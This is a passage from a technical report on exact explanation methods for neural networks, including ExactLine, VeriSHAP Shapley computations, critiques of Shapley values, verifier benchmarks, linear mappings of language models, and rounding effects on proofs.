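The last two columns suggest that the errors of 24 to 45% come more from the stopping rule than from sampling itself. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points, the left sum needs, on average, a number of points within the range of 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues had found sufficient. Exact values take between 19 and 52 times as many gradients as the left sum, which is hard to justify for a picture meant only to be looked at. They are more useful for checking a sample of cases and choosing the number of points, as Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend. The trapezoidal rule was better on average, but it was worse for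 some images on every network.

Practice has not changed much. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method that explains image classifiers through concepts, approximates the integral with 50 to 300 points. If its networks behaved like the three above, 300 points would be enough for most images, but 50 would not.

ExactLine itself took only seconds without a graphics card, including on networks with more than 60,000 units. Some experiments took a few minutes because they required computing thousands of gradients. But the algorithm took over an hour on large classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, which Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute to very large max-pooling layers. They note that rounding can slightly shift the ends of the pieces, but they found these errors too small to matter in practice.

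Sotoudeh and Thakur used the same tool to measure how quickly the local formula changes as the input moves away from an image. They followed the line from each image to a slightly altered copy that the network assigned to another class. On average across the images, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. So neighbouring formulas in these networks were often dissimilar, even when the change was too small to see. Networks trained to resist such alterations had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change.

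### From one path to every order

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input by convention. *IG2* (2024) traces path attributions to the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method and replaces the line with a path adapted to the network. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that the attributions add up to the same total along every path, including in ReLU networks. The total therefore can't be used to decide which path is right.

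Shapley values are also path attributions, but they can be computed without gradients. Switching the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values traces a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. A feature's Shapley value is the change in score when it is switched, averaged over all such paths. With three features, the box has eight corners, one for each coalition, which is the set of features at their actual values.

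| Coalition | Input to the network | h1 | h2 | Score v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x2 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 0.8, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |

The Shapley formula from the start of the report weights each change in the score by how many features are already present. For three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining one feature and 1/3 for joining two:

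φ_1 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·1.6 + (1/6)·0.4 + (1/3)·2.0 = 1.0

φ_2 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·1.6 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·1.6 = 0.8

φ_3 = (1/3)·(−0.4) + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·(−0.4) + (1/3)·0 = −0.2

These numbers come from the hidden units. The term 2h1 adds 1.6 to the score only when x1 and x2 are both present, so each gets half, 0.8. In half of the orders, x3 comes before x1 and switches h2 on, and x1 then switches it off. Averaged over all orders, this adds 0.2 to x1's share.

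### Settling many coalitions at once

The table doubles in length with each added feature, and computing Shapley values is #P-hard for ReLU networks. VeriSHAP, Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, saves work by using bound propagation to bound whole groups of coalitions. In each group, some features are in every coalition, some are in none, and the rest may be in or out.

To find φ_i, the program needs two things from each group. One is a lower and an upper limit on the contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for all coalitions S in it. The other is the group's total weight, which has a closed form. If a group has r features that are always in and s − r that are always out, its weight is

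Λ = 1 / [(s + 1) · C(s, r)]

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. The number of free features drops out, so the program never has to go through the coalitions to add up their weights. Multiplying each group's limits by its weight and summing over the groups gives guaranteed limits on φ_i.

Take x1 in the example. At first there is one group containing all four coalitions of x2 and x3, with weight 1. Contributions lie between 0 and 2, so φ_1 does too. Splitting on x2 gives two groups with weight 1/2 each. With x2 in, contributions run from 1.6 to 2.0, and with x2 out, from 0 to 0.4. That narrows φ_1 to between 0.8 and 1.2. Splitting both groups on x3 leaves single coalitions and the exact value of 1.0. (These are the tightest possible limits, and bound propagation may return looser ones.)

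For x2 the program can stop earlier. After a split on x1, the contribution of x2 is 1.6 if x1 is in and 0 if it is out, so φ_2 is 0.8 regardless of x3. Boetius and colleagues prove that the program can always stop splitting a group when the score is linear over it. The contribution of feature i is then its weight times its distance from the baseline, and linear bounds give that number exactly. For a fully linear model, a single group is enough.

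To use bound propagation, the program has to turn coalitions into ranges of inputs. It represents each coalition as a list of zeros and ones and lets the entries for free features take any value between zero and one. Some of these inputs correspond to no coalition, which could make the limits looser. In a test on three small datasets, this added almost nothing to the looseness that bound propagation itself caused.

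The full algorithm computes all the Shapley values together. It bounds the score v over groups of coalitions of all n features and uses the same groups for every feature. This avoids a lot of repetition but means a group is finished only when v is constant on it, which is stricter than requiring a constant contribution. In the example, four groups cover the eight coalitions. The score is 1.1 with x1 and x2 in, −0.5 with x1 in and x2 out, −0.9 with x1 out and x3 in, and −0.5 with x1 and x3 out. At each step, the program splits the groups that add most to the remaining uncertainty, on the feature for which the score's slope could be steepest.

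### Times on tabular data

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, the enumeration program in the widely used shap library. In these tests, v is an average over 100 background samples, which supply the values of the absent features. The table shows the median running time in seconds for ten inputs per dataset on an Nvidia L40S graphics card with 48 GB of memory. "Within 10%" means that every Shapley value is known with an error of at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means that the program ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

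| Dataset | Features | Hidden ReLU units | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 64 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit card default | 23 | 192 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Cars | 25 | 64 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | 16 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
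| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | – | 13 | – | – |

Enumeration is faster than VeriSHAP up to 2^20 coalitions, but runs out of memory from 2^22. The exact column probably makes VeriSHAP look better than it is, because enumeration doesn't have to run out of memory at this size. The car data has 2^25 coalitions, or about 34 million. With 100 background samples, enumeration requires 3.4 billion runs of the network at 1,856 multiplications each, or roughly six trillion multiplications. A graphics card of this kind can do tens of trillions per second, and storing one score per coalition takes only about 130 MB. Enumerating the coalitions in batches should therefore take much less than VeriSHAP's 316 seconds.

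The sonar result is more impressive because batches don't help with 60 features, which have more than 10^18 coalitions. VeriSHAP got within 10% in 13 seconds. That is still coarse for this many features. If all 60 shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so limits of plus or minus 10% may leave even the sign of most values unknown. In a separate run on one sonar input, VeriSHAP narrowed the limits to 1.13% within 400 seconds.

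VeriSHAP failed to find tight limits on three other datasets: hepatitis C with 28 features, lung cancer with 56 and online news with 58. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the lung cancer network has eight hidden units, an eighth as many as the sonar network, and four fewer features. The hepatitis C network classified only 25% of its test samples correctly, so poor training might contribute, but the paper doesn't test this. Users can at least recognise such cases early, because the width of the first limits predicts the number of groups the program will need (with a correlation of 0.96 on logarithmic scales).

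Linear pieces shorten the running time. On the mushroom data, computing the exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a network with the same number of units and the smooth tanh function. The tanh network's values were within 0.1% after 61 seconds, so most of the 670 seconds went into removing the last 0.1% of error.

Sampling is faster for a single estimate. On the mushroom data, KernelSHAP, the best-known sampling method, took about 3.5 seconds per estimate with as many samples as fitted in memory, compared with 25 seconds for the exact answer. But repeating the estimate 100 times to see how much it varies takes 346 seconds, and even then the estimates were less accurate than VeriSHAP's limits. Exact values can also be used to measure how accurate the estimators are. LeverageSHAP, a newer sampling method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR, which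 had done well on tree models, was erratic on neural networks.

### An image with 2^64 coalitions

Boetius and colleagues explained a convolutional network's score for the class 4 on an image of a handwritten 2. They divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid of superpixels, blocks of pixels that switch together. The network has about 1,600 ReLU units, going by its layer sizes. The 64 superpixels have about 1.8 × 10^19 coalitions, yet VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 34 seconds. It took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits, so at most about two million groups covered all the coalitions.

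According to the paper, this worked because the score was constant over many coalitions. The main reason may be that the baseline was zero, which normally means black, and most of a digit image is already black. Switching a black block from its baseline value to its actual value changes nothing, so each black block halves the number of distinct coalitions. If about 40 of the 64 blocks were black, about 17 million distinct coalitions would remain, fewer than for the car data. This reduction would not occur for a photograph, which has no such blocks.

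Boetius and colleagues also tried the average training image as the baseline, which removes most of these coincidences. They let VeriSHAP run for up to 15 minutes on digits and clothing, and up to two hours on CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, whose networks have about 8,400 and 16,600 ReLU units respectively, again judging by their layer sizes. The 34-second result should not be taken as typical for images.

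In an appendix, Boetius and colleagues test how the time grows with the size of the network. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 units on the mushroom data, which has 22 features. The largest network has about 786,000 parameters. The time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. They explain that nearly all these networks classify the mushrooms equally well, so their scores probably have similar shapes and need similar numbers of splits.

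That is encouraging, but plain enumeration would also take time proportional to the number of parameters, since the number of coalitions stays the same. The test also covers one input, one easy dataset and one layer. It shows that greater width alone doesn't necessarily make the problem harder, but it doesn't test what happens when a larger network learns a more complicated function.

### Can an exact Shapley value mislead?

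In the example, x3 has a Shapley value of −0.2, but over the full range from 0 to 1 it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. A user who ranks the features' importance by Shapley value would conclude that x3 matters to this decision.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They found that a feature's exact Shapley value need not reflect whether the feature is relevant. Sampling or verification cannot fix this mismatch, because the values are already exact.

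Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The class is 1 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) therefore has class 0. The only minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3, x4}, because with those three at 0 the class is 0 for either value of x1, so x1 is irrelevant. But when v(S) is the average class over all values of the absent features, x1 gets the largest value, 0.172, and the other features get −0.120 each.

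They then checked every non-constant function of four such features, 65,534 in total, on all 16 inputs.

| Finding | Functions with at least one case | Cases among 1,048,544 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has the value zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% | 1,664 |

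These percentages include any function with a problem on at least one of its 16 inputs. Across individual inputs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one about 10% of the time, which is too often to dismiss, and comes first about 0.2% of the time. Both sets of figures cover all possible functions, and a trained network is not a random draw from them.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version in the *Communications of the ACM*, gives an even starker example. A decision tree predicts how many activities a student takes up. The prediction is 1 for honours students and 0, 4 or 7 for all others, depending on where they come from and what they study. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status alone decides whether the prediction is 1. Yet honours status gets a Shapley value of exactly 0, while home and subject get about 0.08 and −0.5.

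One reply is that explaining the score is different from explaining the class. The Shapley values here divide up the score, and in the running example x3 does change the score, lowering it by 0.4 points at (0, 0.8, 0.4), but it never determines the class by itself. If v is instead 1 when the network outputs "yes" and 0 when it outputs "no", with the same zero baseline, the Shapley values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the conflict disappears. The student example depends on the same difference. Averaging 0, 4 and 7 treats the classes as quantities, and giving the classes other numbers would change the Shapley values without changing which features determine whether the prediction is 1.

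This reply doesn't cover the four-feature example, where v is already the average class. There, the value given to x1 reflects its effect on an average, whereas a reason for the prediction would have to help guarantee it. Learning that x1 = 0 raises the share of inputs with class 1 from 3/16 to 3/8, because class 1 is impossible when x1 = 1. This fact is perhaps interesting, and 0.172 reflects it, but it is no reason for the prediction of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang are right that a list of "most important features" headed by x1 would mislead most readers. I think they go too far in calling the concept "fundamentally flawed" on that basis, since somebody could sensibly want to know what the value measures.

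Relevance also depends on the range chosen for the features, since x3 becomes relevant when each feature can move by at most 0.5. Anyone who uses relevance to argue that the value of −0.2 is misleading first has to justify letting the features vary over their full range.

The other reply is that v is a choice, and a different v can give irrelevant features a value of 0. Let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient for the class and 0 if it isn't. In the four-feature example, x2, x3 and x4 get 1/3 each and x1 gets 0. In general, a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its value is always 0.

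The critics have also moved in this direction. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) grant that the negative results might seem to rule out Shapley values, but they argue for keeping them with a new definition of the scores and a practical way to estimate them. By July 2026, Marques-Silva (2026) was presenting the task as correcting Shapley values, in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Boetius and colleagues say they don't aim to defend SHAP's axioms, and they leave other choices of v to future work.

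For ReLU networks, the correction makes each coalition harder to score. With the usual v, scoring a coalition takes one run of the network, or a hundred runs with background data. With a v based on sufficiency, it requires checking whether the prediction stays the same for every value of the absent features, which is the coNP-complete query that made explanations slow in the previous two sections. A program can skip this check for any coalition that contains a known sufficient set, but it still has to find the minimal sufficient sets among up to 2^n coalitions.

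## Do these methods carry over to the networks in use today?

The largest network that FaVeX explained has about 230,000 ReLU units. Standard image classifiers have millions of these units, and current language models have billions of parameters and mostly use other activation functions. The linear formula works well on large networks but not with other activation functions. Verifiers can handle many activation functions but only fairly small networks, which limits the explanations that rely on them.

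### The linear formula for a large image classifier

VGG-16, a standard classifier for the ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters. It takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 inputs, and returns 1,000 logits. Its layer sizes imply about 15.5 billion multiplications per forward pass and about 13.6 million ReLU units. The next table assumes a graphics card that performs 15 trillion multiplications per second, each paired with an addition. All the figures are calculated, not measured, and real programs would be a few times slower because they rarely use a card's full capacity.

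| Result | Work | Multiplications | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for one logit | One forward and one backward pass | 31 billion | 2 milliseconds |
| Formulas for all 1,000 logits | One forward and 1,000 backward passes | 15.5 trillion | 1 second |
| Distance to the edge of the region | At most one backward pass per ReLU unit | At most 2 × 10^17 | At most 4 hours |

The full matrix A has about 150 million entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up 0.6 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Comparing the predicted class with the runner-up requires only two rows.

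The four hours are a generous upper limit, because a unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image and has a short backward pass. But the distance is likely to be disappointingly small. If the values that the units receive are spread over a range of about 1, the smallest of the 13.6 million values is typically below a ten-millionth. A change far smaller than one brightness step in an image file then switches that unit, unless its gradient is also tiny. Max pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small window, adds about 1.5 million more places where the formula can change. The exact formula for a photograph therefore probably holds for almost no other photograph.

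The results of Sotoudeh and Thakur on much smaller networks suggest that neighbouring formulas are not similar, although they may still be in networks with millions of units, where one unit hardly alters the formula.

### What a verifier can do in one query

The best public evidence on verifiers comes from a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven programs on 25 benchmarks, each a set of networks, properties to prove and time limits. The organisers ran every program on rented machines of equal cost, gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics card, and FaVeX builds on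 the same method.

An explanation needs many such queries. The last column of the next table shows how long the deletion algorithm would take if it tested each feature once and every query used its full time limit. For images, each pixel's three colour values count as one feature.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Features to test | Limit per query | Calculated upper limit per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
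| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 10 minutes |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 10 minutes |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1,024 | 100 s | 28 hours |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 1,024 | 100 s | 28 hours |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 3,136 | 100 s | 3.6 days |

Most explanations would finish sooner, because many queries end before the limit. For CIFAR-10 images and its largest network, FaVeX took about a tenth of the time its query limits allowed, though it left many pixels undecided. If the same ratio held for TinyImageNet, one explanation would take about nine hours.

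VGG-16 is also in the competition, in a second track for benchmarks that fewer teams voted for. Its queries range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. The deletion algorithm starts with easy queries, which get harder as it frees more pixels, so a program that settles the single-pixel queries could begin an explanation but might not get far. At 100 seconds for each of the 50,176 pixels, an explanation would take at most 58 days.

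The choice of queries affects how much we can conclude from these benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image that simple bound propagation could settle, so the remaining queries are harder than average. But its networks were trained with such bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks. The same is true of the large networks in the FaVeX experiments.

### Why the parameter count is a poor guide

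Some of the competition's largest networks have very few inputs. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and another goes up to 68 million with five. Such networks show that verification can scale to many parameters, but explaining a prediction made from five numbers is a much smaller task than explaining one made from 50,000 pixels.

A network can also become harder to verify without any change in what it computes. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that units which used to stay on or off throughout the range now switch. One way to do this uses the identity

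z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

which holds for every z. Suppose a unit always receives a positive value z between 1 and 3, so it is always on. With c = 2, the right-hand side replaces it by two units that both switch in the middle of the range. The output stays the same, but the verifier now has two undecided units where it had none. The rewriting also cuts a linear region in two, with the same formula on both sides, so the distance to the nearest edge can shrink although the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

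The sentence classifier in the table is an example of how verification is currently applied to language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network, which has 128 ReLU units, classifies a 30-number version of that list. The proof covers only this small network. A sufficient set would consist of some of the 30 numbers, which mean nothing to a reader, and the language model would remain unexplained.

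### Which layers keep a network piecewise linear

The local affine map exists only if the network is piecewise linear, and this depends on every type of layer it contains.

| Layer | Piecewise linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling | Yes | Both take weighted sums with fixed weights |
| Batch normalisation after training | Yes | It scales and shifts by stored constants |
| Skip connection | Yes | It adds two piecewise linear functions |
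| Max pooling | Yes | max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) |
| Leaky ReLU | Yes | It has one slope for positive numbers and another for negative ones |
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | No | It divides by a size computed from the input itself |
| GELU, Swish, SwiGLU | No | They replace ReLU's corner with a curve |
| Softmax attention | No | It multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input |

Batch normalisation is on the list only after training, because during training it uses averages over the current batch of examples. RMSNorm does not qualify, even though it applies no curved function to individual features. Doubling its input also doubles the divisor, so the output stays the same, whereas a linear function would double its output.

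VGG-16 and the residual networks commonly used for images pass this test, so their formulas are exact. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, normally fail it because of their normalisation, activation function and attention. Barua and colleagues accept that a network with smooth activations can't be divided exactly into linear pieces, and they list vision transformers as future work for Re3.

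The definitions of sufficient sets and Shapley values do not depend on linear pieces, so they still make sense in a smooth network. Verifiers can enclose a curve between two straight lines, and α,β-CROWN does this for attention as well. In a ReLU network, branch and bound ends with a linear problem once it has fixed the state of every unit. A smooth network has no such end point, because a curved function stays curved however finely the verifier cuts its range, so some queries may never be settled. Shapley values, which need only finitely many coalitions, remain exact but take longer to compute, as Boetius and colleagues found with tanh.

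The competition's vision transformers indicate what these methods can currently handle. They have two or three layers with three attention heads, and the team that proposed them replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A language model with 3 billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large as these transformers.

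### Writing a language model's output as a linear function

One can nevertheless obtain an exact linear formula for a transformer's output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the list has 3,072 entries. The layers then compute an output embedding y, from which the model scores every possible next token. Golden runs the model as usual but treats some intermediate results as constants when computing the gradient:

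- In RMSNorm, the divisor stays at its current value.
- In SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish(W·x) by Z·x, the first factor stays at its current value.
- In attention, the weights given to each token stay at their current values.

Only multiplications by fixed numbers and additions remain. Many of these models also have no added constants in their linear layers, so the output is exactly

y = J₁·x₁ + J₂·x₂ + … + J_k·x_k

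with one matrix J_i for each token's embedding x_i. This resembles the masked product for ReLU networks, with other numbers in place of the mask's zeros and ones. The ordinary gradient, without frozen terms, does not reproduce y.

The relative error of the reconstruction was about 10^−3 with 16-bit numbers and 10^−6 with 32-bit numbers. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports an error below 10^−13 with 64-bit numbers, so the remaining error comes from rounding. The models include Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The 70-billion-parameter model had its weights compressed to 4 bits.

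Computing the full set of matrices for Llama 3.2 3B on an eight-token input took about 10 seconds on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. This measured time gives a rough check on the estimate for VGG-16. The eight matrices have 75 million entries in total and take about 74 trillion multiplications to compute. At the same rate, the 1,000 formulas for VGG-16 would take about two seconds. Golden also reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in 64-bit precision on a 40 GB card. That figure needs some caution, because the model's 14 billion weights take up 112 GB in that precision, more than the card can hold.

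Memory becomes a problem for longer texts. With 1,000 tokens, the matrices for Llama 3.2 3B would take up about 38 GB. Golden therefore also offers an approximate method that finds only the strongest directions in each matrix. It found the top 16 directions for inputs of up to 100 tokens, and the single strongest one for just over 400 tokens on an 80 GB card. Explaining the score of one candidate token doesn't require the whole matrix. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of y, so a single backward pass gives its exact formula in the embeddings, just as it gives one row of A.

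A formula with thousands of coefficients per token is unreadable, so Golden splits each matrix into directions, ordered by strength, and looks up the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to them. A few directions account for nearly all of each matrix. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge" and "Marin", along with words with no clear connection to the text.

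In another experiment, Golden took the matrix from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices contain something usable beyond the input they came from. But Golden reports only three examples, calls them pilot results, and gives no success rate or comparison with simpler ways of steering a model.

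### An identity at one point

The small error does not show that the formula explains how the model behaves. For any function and any input other than zero, many matrices turn that input into the function's output, including ones unrelated to how the function works. The value of Golden's matrices therefore depends on whether the frozen terms are sensible ones to freeze.

Swish, defined as Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), is a simple example of what can go wrong. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Fixing it at its value for the current input gives a line through the origin that has the same value as Swish at that input.

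| Input | Swish | Frozen slope | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 |

At x = 2, the frozen formula 0.881·x gives the exact value of Swish. If x rises to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109, but the formula rises by only 0.088. At x = −2, raising x slightly lowers Swish, but the formula frozen there gives an increase. In a ReLU network, the mask is constant throughout the region, so the frozen slope equals the actual one. Arcadia Science relies on this in ReLU networks without added constants, where the ordinary gradient reproduces the output to nearly the limit of the computer's precision.

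An ordinary tangent also matches a smooth function exactly at one point. For Swish at 2, the tangent is 1.091·x − 0.420, which gives 1.871 at 2.1, correct to three decimals. It has the right slope but leaves a constant that isn't attributed to any input. Golden's formula removes that constant, but its slope is wrong, so the tangent is clearly better for predicting the effect of a small change.

The frozen formula isn't unique either, because SwiGLU multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and both "2 times the second factor" and "3 times the first factor" are exact. Golden freezes the first factor and so traces the output back through the second. Freezing the second factor and the sigmoid inside the first would give different matrices with the same tiny error. The reader has to know which parts were frozen, just as they have to know the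 baseline in an attribution.

Freezing the attention weights also leaves out part of the explanation, because a token can affect the output by changing how much weight the model gives to other tokens. The matrices show the result of that weighting but not what caused it.

Golden acknowledges the limited range, calling the models "pointwise" linear and noting that the matrices differ greatly even a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between them. But replacing one word with another is a large jump in the embeddings, so users who want to know what the model would have written with one word changed need a formula that holds further away. This one has to be recomputed for the new text.

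### What rounding does to a guarantee

Proofs about networks usually assume real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer keeps about 16 significant digits in a 64-bit number, 7 in a 32-bit number and 3 in a 16-bit number, and it rounds after almost every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different graphics cards split long sums in different ways, so the same network can return slightly different logits on each.

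This problem came up in the 2025 competition, where some inputs changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the results twice, first accepting only counterexamples that worked on their own machine, then also accepting those that missed by no more than 0.000001. According to a message from the VNN-COMP organisers to participants, the only effect on the ranking was that fifth and sixth place swapped.

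These are the numbers of proofs that Kaulen and colleagues credit to the six programs meant to give sound proofs.

| Program | Proofs, strict check | Proofs, with tolerance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |

For each program, the difference equals the increase in answers counted as wrong. So 51 of these 6,432 proofs, or 0.8%, concern properties for which another input came within a millionth of being a counterexample. Such a proof may be correct for real numbers, but it gives little assurance about a deployed network whose rounding errors are of the same size.

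Anyone can check a counterexample by running it on the machine where the network will be used, but a proof covers infinitely many inputs and can't be tested this way. A proof can allow for rounding by including a margin. If rounding can shift each logit by at most 0.00002, the predicted class is safe as long as its proven lead over every other class is more than 0.00004. Verifiers normally stop once they have proved any lead above zero, which may be too small. Requiring a lead of 0.001 would cover ordinary 32-bit rounding in many networks, but explanations would have to fix a few more features.

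The verifier's own arithmetic needs the same care. If a program computes a lower limit of 0.0000001 with rounded numbers, the true limit may be below zero. The program can avoid this error by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The PyRAT team states that its program stays sound under floating-point arithmetic. Programming errors are a separate risk. One benchmark tests for them with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims a proof for one of these networks almost certainly has a bug. As a longer-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

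### Inputs close to a switch

Rounding can change an explanation even when it doesn't change the prediction. In the running example with x1 = x3 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.8, the input to h2 is x3 − x1 = 0, so h2 is off and the slopes are (2, 2, 0). If another program computes x3 as 0.1 + 0.2, which in 64-bit arithmetic is about 6 × 10^−17 larger than 0.3, the input to h2 becomes slightly positive and h2 switches on. The score is still −0.3 to 16 digits, but the slopes are now (3, 2, −1), so in the explanation, x3 goes from irrelevant to lowering the score.

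Such a coincidence is rare with three features, but it is almost certain to happen somewhere among the 13.6 million ReLU units of VGG-16. If the units' inputs are again spread over a range of about 1 and rounding shifts each by about a millionth, on the order of ten units will be in different states on two machines. With 16-bit numbers and errors of about a thousandth, on the order of ten thousand units will differ. These are rough calculations, and most of the differing units will have little effect on the formula.

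Rounding a ReLU network's weights to 4 bits produces another ReLU network with its own exact formula, which must be computed from the rounded weights rather than the originals. If the program also rounds the values passed between layers to a few levels, the output changes in steps, and its true slope is zero almost everywhere. The usual formula then describes the network without this second rounding, which the steps approximate. A quick check is to compute the formula in both the precision used in deployment and 64-bit arithmetic, and to report only the coefficients on which the two agree.
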